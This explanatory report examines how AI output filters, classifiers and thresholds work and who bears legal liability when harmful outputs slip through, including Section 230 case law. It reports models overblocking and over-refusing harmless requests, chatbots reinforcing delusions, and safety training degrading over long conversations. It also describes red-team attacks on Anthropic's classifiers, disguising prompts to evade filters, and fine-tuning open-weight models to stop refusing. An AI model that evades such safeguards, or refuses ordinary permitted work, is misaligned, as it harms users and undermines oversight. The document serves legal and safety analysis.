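# Liability for Harmful Outputs of AI Systems with Output Filters

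## How output filters work and who controls them

An output filter is a separate check on what an AI model has generated. It can block, replace or flag the text, usually before anyone reads it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all provide one in some form. Filters still miss some harmful text, such as a wrong dose or a false claim that a real person committed a crime. Liability law determines who pays for any resulting loss.

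Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reviews the early chatbot cases and finds that American courts have so far mostly applied ordinary rules of negligence, product liability and defamation to such claims. The firm expects later cases to depend on how companies designed, trained and deployed their systems. The relevant facts may include small details, such as who moved a slider from "medium" to "high".

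### One request, from prompt to answer

When a person types a question into a company's website assistant, the company's software adds its own standing instructions, called the system prompt, and sends both to the model. On many services, the question first goes through a classifier, a smaller AI system that here sorts text into harmful and harmless. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a question that fails this check on the Azure service returns an error. Otherwise, the model writes its answer piece by piece, and the output filter examines the answer before the company's software displays it.

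*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) lists several types of output filter: banned phrases, classifiers, and a second language model that judges the first one's text. Anthropic chains classifiers together so that one that needs little compute can handle the great majority of conversations. It has also built classifiers that read the model's internal activity instead of its words. These are only loosely separate from the model, but they still produce their own classifications.

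Chatbots often show an answer while the model is still writing it, so readers may see text before a filter has checked it. By default, Amazon's cloud service holds back each portion of the answer until the scan finishes, which causes some delay, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In 2023 Microsoft offered approved customers a faster mode and warned that some harmful passages might reach the reader before the filter reacted. OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only after the whole answer is written, as its developer guide, *Moderation*, explains. A company that displays the text live therefore shows it before receiving any score.

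Filters also break down. If Microsoft's filter is offline or too slow, the answer goes out unfiltered, with an error note in the accompanying data that the customer's software has to look for. MuleSoft's *Azure Content Safety Policy* describes a gateway that sends a language model's traffic through Microsoft's filter and has the customer choose in advance whether an outage stops the traffic or lets it pass unchecked.

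### Four safeguards that look alike from outside

A user who gets no answer can rarely tell why. Anthropic reports both classifier blocks and the model's own refusals to its customers' software as "refusal", with a separate field naming any classifier that fired. People often treat four safeguards as one, although different parties control them and they leave different traces.

The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. This behavior is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so it stays with the model wherever the model is deployed. A trained refusal has no adjustable threshold and produces no score, so when it fails, there is no separate record of a failed check.

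An input check examines the question, so it can stop people who openly ask for something dangerous but does little when an innocent question gets a wrong answer. An output filter examines the answer and may catch the mistake, but only if one of its categories covers it.

Account monitoring tracks behaviour over time. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the process for GPT-5 and later models. The company sorts requests by risk, and a customer whose requests repeatedly score high gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the customer loses access. Customers may attach an anonymous identifier to each of their own users, which allows OpenAI to cut off one person instead of a whole organisation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarises individual conversations and searches the summaries for patterns,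 in order to detect conduct that looks harmful only in bulk. Monitoring usually comes too late to protect the person harmed by the first bad answer, but it can establish what the company knew before a later one.

Companies combine these measures because each one sometimes fails. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, calls this defence in depth and illustrates it as slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the one before.

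### Scores, thresholds and actions

Google's *Safety and content filters*, part of the manual for its business cloud service, describes how a filter turns a classifier's scores into a decision. The filter has four adjustable categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. For each category, it estimates the probability that the text belongs there and, separately, how severe the harm would be. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and the filter sorts each into one of four levels from negligible to high. In Google's example, an answer receives a probability of 0.95 (high) and a severity of 0.43 (medium) for dangerous content, and negligible probabilities for the other three categories. Because one high score is enough to block an answer, the filter deletes it and returns the code "SAFETY" with the scores. The model receives no feedback.

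The threshold is the score above which the filter acts. In another of Google's examples, the model is told to be as mean as possible and to list five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The reply scores 0.72 for harassment, which counts as medium, and the example uses the strictest threshold, so the user sees nothing. The same reply would reach the user if the threshold were set to "high only".

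The probability that a text is unsafe is not a reliable measure of how severe the harm would be. Google's *Safety settings*, which covers a different Google service for app builders, gives the example that "The robot punched me" might receive a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader may consider the slashing worse. That service blocks text based on probability alone. The cloud service's programming interface also uses severity by default, so it could block a sentence with low probability and high severity that the other service would allow.

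Tightening a filter's threshold reduces the harmful text it misses (false negatives) but increases the harmless text it blocks (false positives). How often each error happens depends heavily on the filter and the kind of harm. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it deliberately set the classifiers to catch requests that were probably benign, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". The margin was wide enough that the question "What is protein?" set off the safeguards, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to let more harmless questions through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related interventions by about 85%.

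Blocking is the simplest response to a score over the threshold, but there are others. Fable 5's classifiers pass the request to a weaker model, which answers instead, and the user gets a notice. One of these safeguards, aimed at people building their own AI models, gave no notice at first. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made it visible after researchers complained. Anthropic can also steer the model mid-conversation by adding to its system prompt, or warn the account holder.

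Other filters label text without blocking it. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes an "annotate only" mode, which marks text but lets it through. OpenAI's moderation service always works this way. It only returns flags and scores, and the customer decides whether to withhold the answer, send it to a human reviewer or act against the account.

Changing a filter's threshold does not help with a harm the filter has no category for. OpenAI's list has 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and instructions for illegal acts, but none for wrong medical advice or defamation. Microsoft offers an extra check, off by default, for answers that depart from documents the customer has supplied. It might catch a wrong dose if the documents contain the right one.

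### Who holds the controls

Control of an output filter starts with the developer, the company that trains and supplies the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares four suppliers and finds a different arrangement at each. Anthropic enforces its own policy on its own servers, and outsiders see little of how it does so. Google lets customers set a threshold for each category of content. Amazon offers a configurable filter as a paid layer, and OpenAI offers a free classifier that the customer's software has to call.

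The deployer is the company or person that offers the model to users in a product or service. How much a deployer can change the filters depends on the supplier. Microsoft lets every customer adjust the filter thresholds, separately for questions and answers, but customers need its approval to switch the filters off or set them to "annotate only". A deployer can also add its own safeguards. Anthropic suggests restricting users to a limited set of prompts, adding further filters and suspending people who repeatedly break the rules.

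Defaults may matter more than any of these options, since a busy deployer can easily leave them unchanged. Microsoft's filters block at medium severity by default. Google's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because Google considers those models safe enough without them for most uses. Only its protections against a few core harms, such as content that endangers children, are always on. Two deployers who both keep the defaults can therefore end up with very different systems.

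The filter may come from a company other than the developer or deployer. With MuleSoft's gateway, for example, one company can supply the model, Microsoft the filter, and MuleSoft the connection between them, while the deployer adjusts the filter's thresholds. Each affects whether the user sees a particular answer, and how they share the resulting liability is a separate question.

Users of a hosted service have very little control over its output filters. On Fable 5, Anthropic lets users choose whether a flagged message goes to a weaker model or pauses the conversation. Users have far more control over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues note that the developers of these models have no oversight of what people do with the copies. An output filter is separate software, so whoever runs a copy decides whether to use one, and can also fine-tune the model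 (train it further) until it stops refusing requests. Ansari points out that an outside filter can survive such tampering on a hosted service, but on a private computer the owner can remove it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers of open-weight models generally report nothing on how well their safeguards resist tampering.

### Negligence, strict liability and comparative fault

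To win a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. A defendant who took reasonable care is not liable, however severe the injury. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 Georgia defamation case, treated OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce false statements as evidence that it had not been negligent.

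Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. Its best-known use is against makers of defective products. If a bottle explodes because of a flaw in the glass, the manufacturer is liable even if its inspections were excellent. The injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

Comparative fault divides damages according to each party's share of the blame. If a court puts a loss at $100,000 and finds the injured person 20% responsible, that person recovers $80,000. In many US states, a claimant who bears more than half the blame recovers nothing.

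### The clinic example

In a hypothetical case, a clinic has an assistant on its website that answers patients' questions about appointments and medicines. The clinic is the deployer, and a developer supplies both the model and the output filter. Unlike OpenAI's filter, this one has a category for dangerous medical advice. It blocks any answer that scores above 0.5 in that category, and the clinic can change this threshold in a settings menu.

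A patient with rheumatoid arthritis has a new prescription for methotrexate. Patients with this condition take the drug once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. The patient asks the assistant how to take the tablets. The assistant's reply is polite but wrongly gives a daily dose. The patient follows the advice for six days and ends up in intensive care.

The route past the filter can vary, and so can the harm:

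- The filter misses the answer. The threshold stands at the developer's default of 0.5. Nothing in the sentence looks alarming, the answer scores 0.1, and the patient sees it.
- The clinic had loosened the threshold. Patients had complained that the assistant kept blocking ordinary questions about medicines, so a manager raised the setting to 0.8. The answer scores 0.6, which the default would have stopped.
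- The user disguised the purpose. Here the patient knows that the drug is a weekly one but wants to take more of it, hoping for faster relief, and the assistant has already declined to help. The patient then poses as a nurse preparing a training sheet and asks for a daily schedule. The assistant supplies one, and the filter scores it at 0.2.
- The filter flagged the exchange and nobody acted. In this version the clinic has set the category to flag instead of block. The answer scores 0.9 and goes out to the patient, and a copy lands in a review queue that both the clinic and the developer can open. Neither opens it during the six days.
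- The output is a false accusation. There is no dose in this version. A patient asks about one of the clinic's doctors, and the assistant replies that the doctor lost a licence in another state for stealing opioids. Nothing of the kind happened. No category covers false statements about people, every score is close to zero, and the doctor has never used the assistant.

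## What filters reduce and what they miss

Visible harm is harm that fits one of the filter's categories, so a company can count it. Residual harm is all the harm that still occurs with the filter in place. Some of it is false negatives within those categories, such as the daily methotrexate dose in the clinic example. The rest falls outside every category, so the accusation against the doctor, for example, would never appear in the filter's statistics, however many patients read it.

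Filters may reduce visible harm more than total harm. Suppose a model produces 1,000 harmful outputs that fall within the filter's categories and 500 that fall outside them, and the filter catches 95% of the first group. Visible harm falls by 95%, from 1,000 outputs to 50, while total harm falls by 63%, from 1,500 to 550. The company can calculate only the 95% because nobody has counted the 500 outputs outside the categories.

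### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even within its categories, a filter with a high catch rate can be wrong most of the times it acts. Take 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest:

- Of the 1,000 harmful outputs, it blocks 950 and lets 50 through.
- Of the 999,000 harmless outputs, it blocks 4,995.
- Of its 5,945 blocks, 950 are correct, or 16%.

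The filter wrongly blocks only one harmless output in 200, but harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so most of the outputs it blocks are harmless. It still reduces the share of harmful outputs among those that reach users from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000.

Whether that is worth 4,995 wrongful blocks depends on how bad each error is. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a comparison of moderation models, weighs the two errors with a formula:

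R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here R is the loss per output, measured in wrongful blocks, π is the share of outputs that are harmful, FA is the share of harmless outputs that the filter blocks, and Miss is the share of harmful outputs that it lets through. λ is the number of wrongful blocks that would be as bad as one miss. For the million outputs above, the total loss is 1,000λ without a filter and 4,995 + 50λ with one, so the filter is worth running if λ is above about 5.3. λ is well above that for an output that gives a potentially fatal dose, but it may not be for a mildly rude reply.

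The 95% catch rate applies to a single output. If the model produces 20 harmful outputs and the filter has an independent 95% chance of catching each, it has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of catching all of them and a 64% chance of missing at least one.

A filter that misses one sentence will probably miss a similar one, so its errors are not independent. In an extreme case, a filter might always catch 19 kinds of harmful answer and always miss a twentieth. If someone picks one kind at random and asks for it 20 times, there is a 5% chance that all 20 answers get through and a 95% chance that none do. Someone who deliberately looks for the gap has a much better than 5% chance of finding it, and can then keep using it. Account monitoring can limit how many answers get through, because the company may suspend the person before the twentieth attempt.

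### What Anthropic's tests measured

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its own filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an input classifier that checks the question and an output classifier that checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written "constitution" of harmful and permissible content. The input classifier also detects attempts to get around the output classifier.

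That system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who built its successor. The successor chains a classifier that needs little computing power to a stronger one and reads each answer together with the question. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. That is 500 per million, compared with 5,945 in the worked example, though some of the 500 may really have been harmful. It also needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the team's first question-and-answer classifier.

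A low flag rate does not measure how much harmful output gets through. To test this, Anthropic had people attack the filters and try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one method worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model. Attackers found 13 such methods in 695,000 attempts on the older design, and two in 226,000 attempts on a classifier that read question and answer together. At the older design's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, so luck may explain some of the improvement.

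In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the finished system, no one found a method that worked fully on all eight questions. This is good evidence that getting past the filter takes a lot of effort, but it is not a catch rate, and it covers only weapons. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal methods for getting past an earlier two-stage version, but they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

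People usually evade filters by disguising the question or the answer so that it looks harmless, but the disguise also makes the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, it got 74.2% right, but its score fell to 49% and 32.3% under two kinds of disguise. Some of what gets past a filter is therefore less useful to an attacker than an ordinary answer would have been, although the drop in quality varies widely between methods.

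### Comparing guard models

Guard models are classifiers that a deployer can run on the output of any model, and many are free to download. Hu tested four of them on the same items from six public collections, roughly half of them harmful and half harmless. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless ones. WildGuard missed 10.9% and wrongly flagged 13.1%, but its training data overlapped with one of the collections. ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

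Reflection, an AI company, released a newer guard called Iris in November 2026 and compared it with seven open models (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026, *Iris Content Guard*). When each model's threshold was set to flag at most 5% of safe responses, Iris caught 93.2% of harmful responses and the next best model caught 65.7%. The other models used 2 to 14 times as much computing power per item. Reflection designed both the guard and the test, so an outside test might show a smaller lead.

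The table applies these error rates to the same million outputs, 1,000 of them harmful.

| Filter | Harmful outputs that pass | Harmless outputs blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 50 | 4,995 | 16% |
| Iris Content Guard (Ovalle and colleagues) | 68 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| WildGuard (Hu) | 109 | 130,869 | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Hu) | 345 | 47,952 | 1.3% |
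| ShieldGemma (Hu) | 502 | 37,962 | 1.3% |

The figures for wrongful blocks probably far overstate the rate on an ordinary service. Some of the test collections contain harmless items that researchers chose because they look harmful, whereas most real traffic is not borderline. But some models also overblock ordinary content. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators flagged 2.4% of a random set of social media posts. Several general-purpose models flagged between 21% and 55% of the same posts, depending on the model and its instructions, while Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6%.

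Deployers who use a general-purpose model as the judge should expect similar variation. In Hu's tests, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of harmful ones. OLMo did not flag a statement, containing no slur, that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. In some tests, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed which error a model made more often.

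Reviewers also sometimes disagree about what counts as harmful. Reflection used a panel of AI judges to label much of Iris's training data, and the panel agreed with the majority of human annotators on 83% of the responses they both reviewed. A catch rate of 95% therefore means that a filter caught 95% of the outputs that reviewers labeled harmful.

### What system cards measure

A system card is a safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. Most of the percentages in OpenAI's cards that could be mistaken for filter results come from tests of the model with the filters off. Each percentage is the share of responses that do not break OpenAI's policies, and it mainly measures trained refusals and other learned behavior.

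OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives three different scores for self-harm:

- 98.7% on difficult cases, which OpenAI built around conversations that its models were handling badly.
- 97.7% in long simulated conversations with an adversarial user.
- 99.9973% on a sample that represents ordinary traffic.

The last figure implies about 27 violations per million outputs, most of which have nothing to do with self-harm. Opposing lawyers could each quote an accurate number from the same document.

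Scores from different system cards are hard to compare, even for the same model. OpenAI gave the August version of GPT-5's default model a score of 0.805 on self-harm instructions in October 2025 and 0.858 in November. Either the test or the grading must have changed, or scores vary by about 0.05 from run to run.

Newer models do not always score higher on safety evaluations. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.959 on difficult self-harm cases, compared with 0.987 for GPT-5.4, but noted that most of the new model's declines were not statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all safety evaluations.

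### Single messages and long conversations

The difference between short and long tests is at issue in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), Raine's parents cite OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which they read as showing that the older GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers sent one message at a time, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. They argue that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o in a way that hid its dangers.

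Longer conversations may not explain all of the 26.5-point drop, because the multi-turn test also used harder material. OpenAI introduced the test because models had nearly reached the top score on the older one, and it chose cases that its models were handling badly. In November 2025 OpenAI described these cases as close to the worst case, usually very long conversations that already contained bad behavior. A test of length alone would put the same request at the start of one conversation and at the end of another.

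On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI nevertheless acknowledged that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the rules.

More recent models do better in long conversations. In OpenAI's simulations, the self-harm score rose from 0.904 for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.955 for GPT-5.2 and 0.977 for GPT-5.4. The faster "Instant" models scored lower, and GPT-5.3 Instant fell to 0.911 from its predecessor's 0.920. OpenAI saw no increase in bad self-harm responses when it tested GPT-5.3 Instant with real users, and said it would investigate why the results differed.

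These simulations score each reply separately, but a small error rate adds up over a conversation. If each reply had a 0.977 chance of containing no violation, and errors were independent, a 30-reply conversation would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one. The simulated users are adversarial, so the risk in an ordinary conversation should be much lower. Still, someone who talks to a chatbot for hours a day gives it many chances to make a mistake.

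Filters that score each message separately have a similar weakness. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation system gave a photograph of a noose a 0% score for self-harm risk, although earlier messages, some of which the system had flagged, made its meaning clear. OpenAI now has a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from across conversations. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, and it reports significant gains over earlier models.

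### Harms that filters seldom see

A false statement can be dangerous even when its wording seems harmless. "Take one tablet every day" is good advice for many medicines but potentially fatal for methotrexate. To catch the error, a filter would need information about the drug, the patient's condition and the correct dose, which makes the task harder than recognising a threat. The invented accusation against the doctor is even harder to detect, because the same sentence might be true of someone else.

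High safety scores are weak evidence that a model avoids this kind of error. GPT-5.4 scored above 95% on several categories of forbidden content, but 62.6% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that graders mark against detailed criteria. GPT-5.2 had scored 63.3%. An answer can miss a criterion without being dangerous, and GPT-5.4 scored 96.6% on a version limited to criteria that physicians agree on. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 was worse at asking for more information when something might be missing. In the clinic example, asking why the patient was taking the drug might have prevented the injury.

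Gradual reinforcement of delusions is also difficult to detect, because the harm comes from agreement that accumulates over many replies. Suppose a user believes that strangers are sending coded messages through car number plates. The chatbot first calls this observant, then helps to keep a list of the plates, and a week later suggests what the pattern might mean. Each reply is friendly and contains nothing that a typical filter category forbids.

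When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had no test for how the model responded to signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, or to emotional dependence on the chatbot. It later wrote a test for each and ran both on the August model, which gave acceptable responses in 27.3% of the difficult mental health cases. After an update in October, the score was 92.6%. This supports both sides of the argument about visible harm, because the problem existed before OpenAI measured it, and the company reduced it quickly once it could measure it. The hallucination rate OpenAI measured barely changed with the same update, going from 0.49 to 0.52.

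In August 2026 OpenAI added evaluations for users under 18, covering subjects including self-harm and eating disorders. It warned that the scores do not show how often such problems occur in typical use.

### When the filter blocks help

Wrongful blocks can cause harm too. Suppose the clinic's patient has already taken methotrexate two days in a row and asks the assistant what to do. The model correctly lists the signs of poisoning and tells the patient to call for emergency help. Because the answer mentions an overdose of a dangerous drug, the filter scores it 0.6 for dangerous medical advice and blocks it, and the filter's statistics count the block as a success.

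Most of the 4,995 wrongful blocks in the worked example would delay the user only a little. But if 1% of the blocked answers contained urgent help, about 50 people would go without it, roughly the same as the number of harmful outputs that got through. The company would be unlikely to hear from these people. They may never learn what the blocked answer said, and unlike someone who receives a dangerous answer, they have nothing to save and show to a lawyer.

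Hu's test items included a person's remark that coming out to their parents was the hardest and most freeing thing they had ever done. Two of the general-purpose models flagged it as unsafe. A filter with that tendency would block more harmless conversations for gay users than for others.

Better detection does not necessarily mean blocking more harmless content. *Exstill* (2026), a chip maker's paper on its own guard, reports that the guard came within about a point of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B on an overall measure of detection but flagged harmless content less than half as often. In biology, GPT-6 Astra shows a more familiar trade-off. It responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests overall than earlier models.

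The disagreement is greatest over suicide. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promotes or depicts self-harm. In May 2024 the company replaced them with instructions to let distressed users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". The Raines regard this as the removal of a vital safeguard. The argument for the newer approach is that a bare refusal can leave a person alone when they most need help. In September 2025 a group of clinicians proposed a middle course, in which the chatbot would immediately say that it is not human and cannot provide the support the person needs, and direct them to someone they trust or to the US crisis line, 988. An output filter could replace a risky answer with that message instead of an error.

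Restrictions also affect people who were never at risk. In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that ChatGPT's mental health restrictions had made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many users without mental health problems, and announced that the company would relax the restrictions in most cases.

### Is a large measured reduction a real gain?

There is a strong case that filters reduce total harm. In the example with 1,500 harmful outputs, the filter prevents 950. It cannot detect another 500, but those would have occurred without it too. Those 500 would have to grow to 1,450 to cancel the benefit, perhaps because users became too trusting. Some increase is plausible, but a near tripling seems unlikely. Filter categories also tend to cover severe harms, such as help with weapons, so the reduction in total harm could be larger than the count suggests.

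Measurement also leads to improvements. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the October update, which involved more than 170 mental health experts, reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. The update changed the model, not a filter, but the same argument applies to filters. A reduction of that size matters even if other problems remain.

A filter should usually reduce visible harm by a larger percentage than total harm, because it has little effect on harms outside its categories. The reduction is still real, but a company with a 95% catch rate has not shown that it prevented 95% of injuries.

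There is much less evidence about injuries than about outputs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Reflection and Hu all graded text in their evaluations, and none followed users to find out whether anyone was hurt. A reader may ignore a harmful answer and suffer no injury, but a single answer that gives the wrong dose may kill someone. Lawsuits describe injuries in detail, but they cannot show how common such injuries are or how many a filter prevented.

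In a September 2025 interview that the Raines quote, Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. That figure could include people whom the chatbot harmed, people it failed to help and people for whom it made no difference, so it is not a count of deaths that ChatGPT caused. It also leaves out anyone who stayed alive because of a conversation.

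## Whether a filtered output is the company's own statement

In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, posted a message accusing the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The firm sued Prodigy as the publisher of the accusation. Three years earlier, a federal court had rejected a similar claim against CompuServe, a rival that did not review what it carried. Prodigy, however, had rules for its message boards, people to enforce them, and software that screened posts for offensive language. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court held that this control made Prodigy a publisher that could be liable for the posts it left up.

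Under that rule, a service that removed nothing was safer from liability than one that removed most of the abuse but missed some. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, and the lawmakers who negotiated the final text wrote that one of its purposes was to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*.

Prodigy's screening software did roughly the same job as an output filter, but on users' posts rather than text from the company's own model. In the United States, the dispute is over whether that difference takes the model's text outside Section 230.

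### What Section 230 protects

Under section 230(c)(1), a court may not hold an online service responsible as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider." The defence has three elements. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the information must come from someone else. A chatbot service should easily meet the first. Defamation claims fit the second well, but claims that a product was badly designed may not, and Quinn Emanuel finds that plaintiffs in chatbot cases have often chosen design claims. The third is the main difficulty for AI services because, as Morrison Foerster points out, the statute does not protect a service's own content.

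An "information content provider" is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. One text can therefore have two providers, and a company that is one of them loses the defence even if a user is the other.

Under the leading test, called the material contribution test, a company helps to develop content only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Contributing to the text alone is not enough. The test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Roommates.com required people looking for housing to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to match them. The court held that the site had contributed materially to what made the allegedly discriminatory content unlawful,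 and so had helped to develop it. The site kept its protection for whatever users wrote in an open comment box.

Section 230(c)(2) separately protects good-faith decisions to restrict access to material that a service considers objectionable. It also covers those who supply the technical means of restricting access, which could include a filter's supplier. If the clinic's filter blocks correct advice about an overdose, the developer could try to use this provision to defend against a claim by the patient who never saw the advice.

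The provision does not obviously help with the daily methotrexate dose, because nobody restricted access to that answer. This gap rarely affects ordinary platforms, because (c)(1) fills it. In *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) stresses that the statute protects a decision to leave a post up as much as one to remove it. But (c)(1) covers only other people's content, so when a filter lets a model's answer through, the developer is protected only if someone else provided the answer.

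### AI that moderates and AI that writes

American courts have come closest to this question in cases about platforms that use AI on their users' content. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) contrasts two lines of decisions from the federal trial court for Northern California. In *Ryan v. X* (2024), the court held that X did not lose Section 230 protection by using generative AI to moderate content. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), Meta's AI had allegedly helped produce advertisements, and the court refused to dismiss the claims on Section 230 grounds.

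Scammers impersonated Forrest, a businessman, in advertisements for fake cryptocurrency investments. Meta's tools allegedly rearranged and optimised the advertisements to attract more clicks. The court let the case continue because it found a factual dispute about Meta's role.

*Bouck* went further, because Meta's tools allegedly wrote some of the lies. The plaintiffs had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads*, the scammers used tools including Advantage+ Creative, which generates text and images for advertisers. They produced at least 86 variations of advertisements with one well-known market analyst. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg cited an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked the tool for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns."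 It produced that line and added new ones, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system."

Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied the offending content. Seeborg agreed that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' inspiration, but held that the language "is still the creation of Meta."

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had shown scam advertisements to more people. Goldman compares the two rulings in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. Section 230 protected Meta for spreading a lie that someone else wrote, but not for helping to write it. In Goldman's view, *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 does not cover anything new that a model adds, although it may still cover material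 that the model repeats word for word.

Seeborg still dismissed *Bouck* in June 2026, under a federal statute that bars many state-law suits over false statements connected with the sale of securities. The plaintiffs had defeated the Section 230 defence by arguing that Meta helped to write the advertisements, but that argument made the suit about Meta's own false statements, so the statute applied. The statute would not bar the doctor's suit in the clinic example, which has nothing to do with securities.

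The dismissal makes an appeals court less likely to review the Section 230 reasoning, but did not reject it. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the March ruling assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, made no findings of fact and does not bind other courts.

### The argument from authorship

A chatbot contributes more to its answers than Meta's tools did to the advertisements, since it usually writes every word. The argument that such answers fall outside Section 230 has five premises:

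1. Section 230(c)(1) protects a company only against liability for information that someone else provided.
2. A company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing information is a provider of it.
3. A chatbot's answer is new text, not a copy of someone else's.
4. The company is responsible for what its model writes.
5. When the answer is unlawful, the model's contribution is part of what makes it so.

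If all five premises hold, the company is a provider of the unlawful content and cannot use the defence. Premises 1 and 2 follow closely from the statute's wording, so the serious disagreement is over the other three.

Defenders of immunity dispute premise 3 by pointing to the source of the text. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023) argues that ChatGPT produces a reasonable continuation of text based on billions of pages that other people wrote. On this view, it is closer to a very elaborate search engine than to an author. A reply in Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, argues that AI companies may call their output a "remix", but that this defence should fail when the plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it.

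The reply works well for invented facts but less well for summaries. Suppose a newspaper falsely reports that a surgeon operated while drunk, and a chatbot repeats the report. If the chatbot quotes the article and names the newspaper, the newspaper provided the information. If it paraphrases the article accurately, it changes only the wording, so the company can argue that it added nothing unlawful. If the chatbot adds that the patient died, which the article did not report, that addition is its own. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) argues that a chatbot cannot be the sole speaker, because its training data and prompts come from others. That may be true, but it does not make the defence succeed, since under premise 2 the company need only have played a part in creating the content.

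Premise 5 concerns what users contribute. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer whom Fortune (2025) interviewed, noted that some courts excuse a company for output that follows from a user's input if the algorithm is "content neutral". Meta made this argument in *Bouck*. It is stronger when a user asks a chatbot to turn "my landlord sells drugs" into a polite letter, which supplies the accusation, than when a user asks "What is my landlord like?", which supplies only a subject. Most prompts fall between the two, and lawyers would disagree about a leading question such as "Why did my landlord go to prison?"

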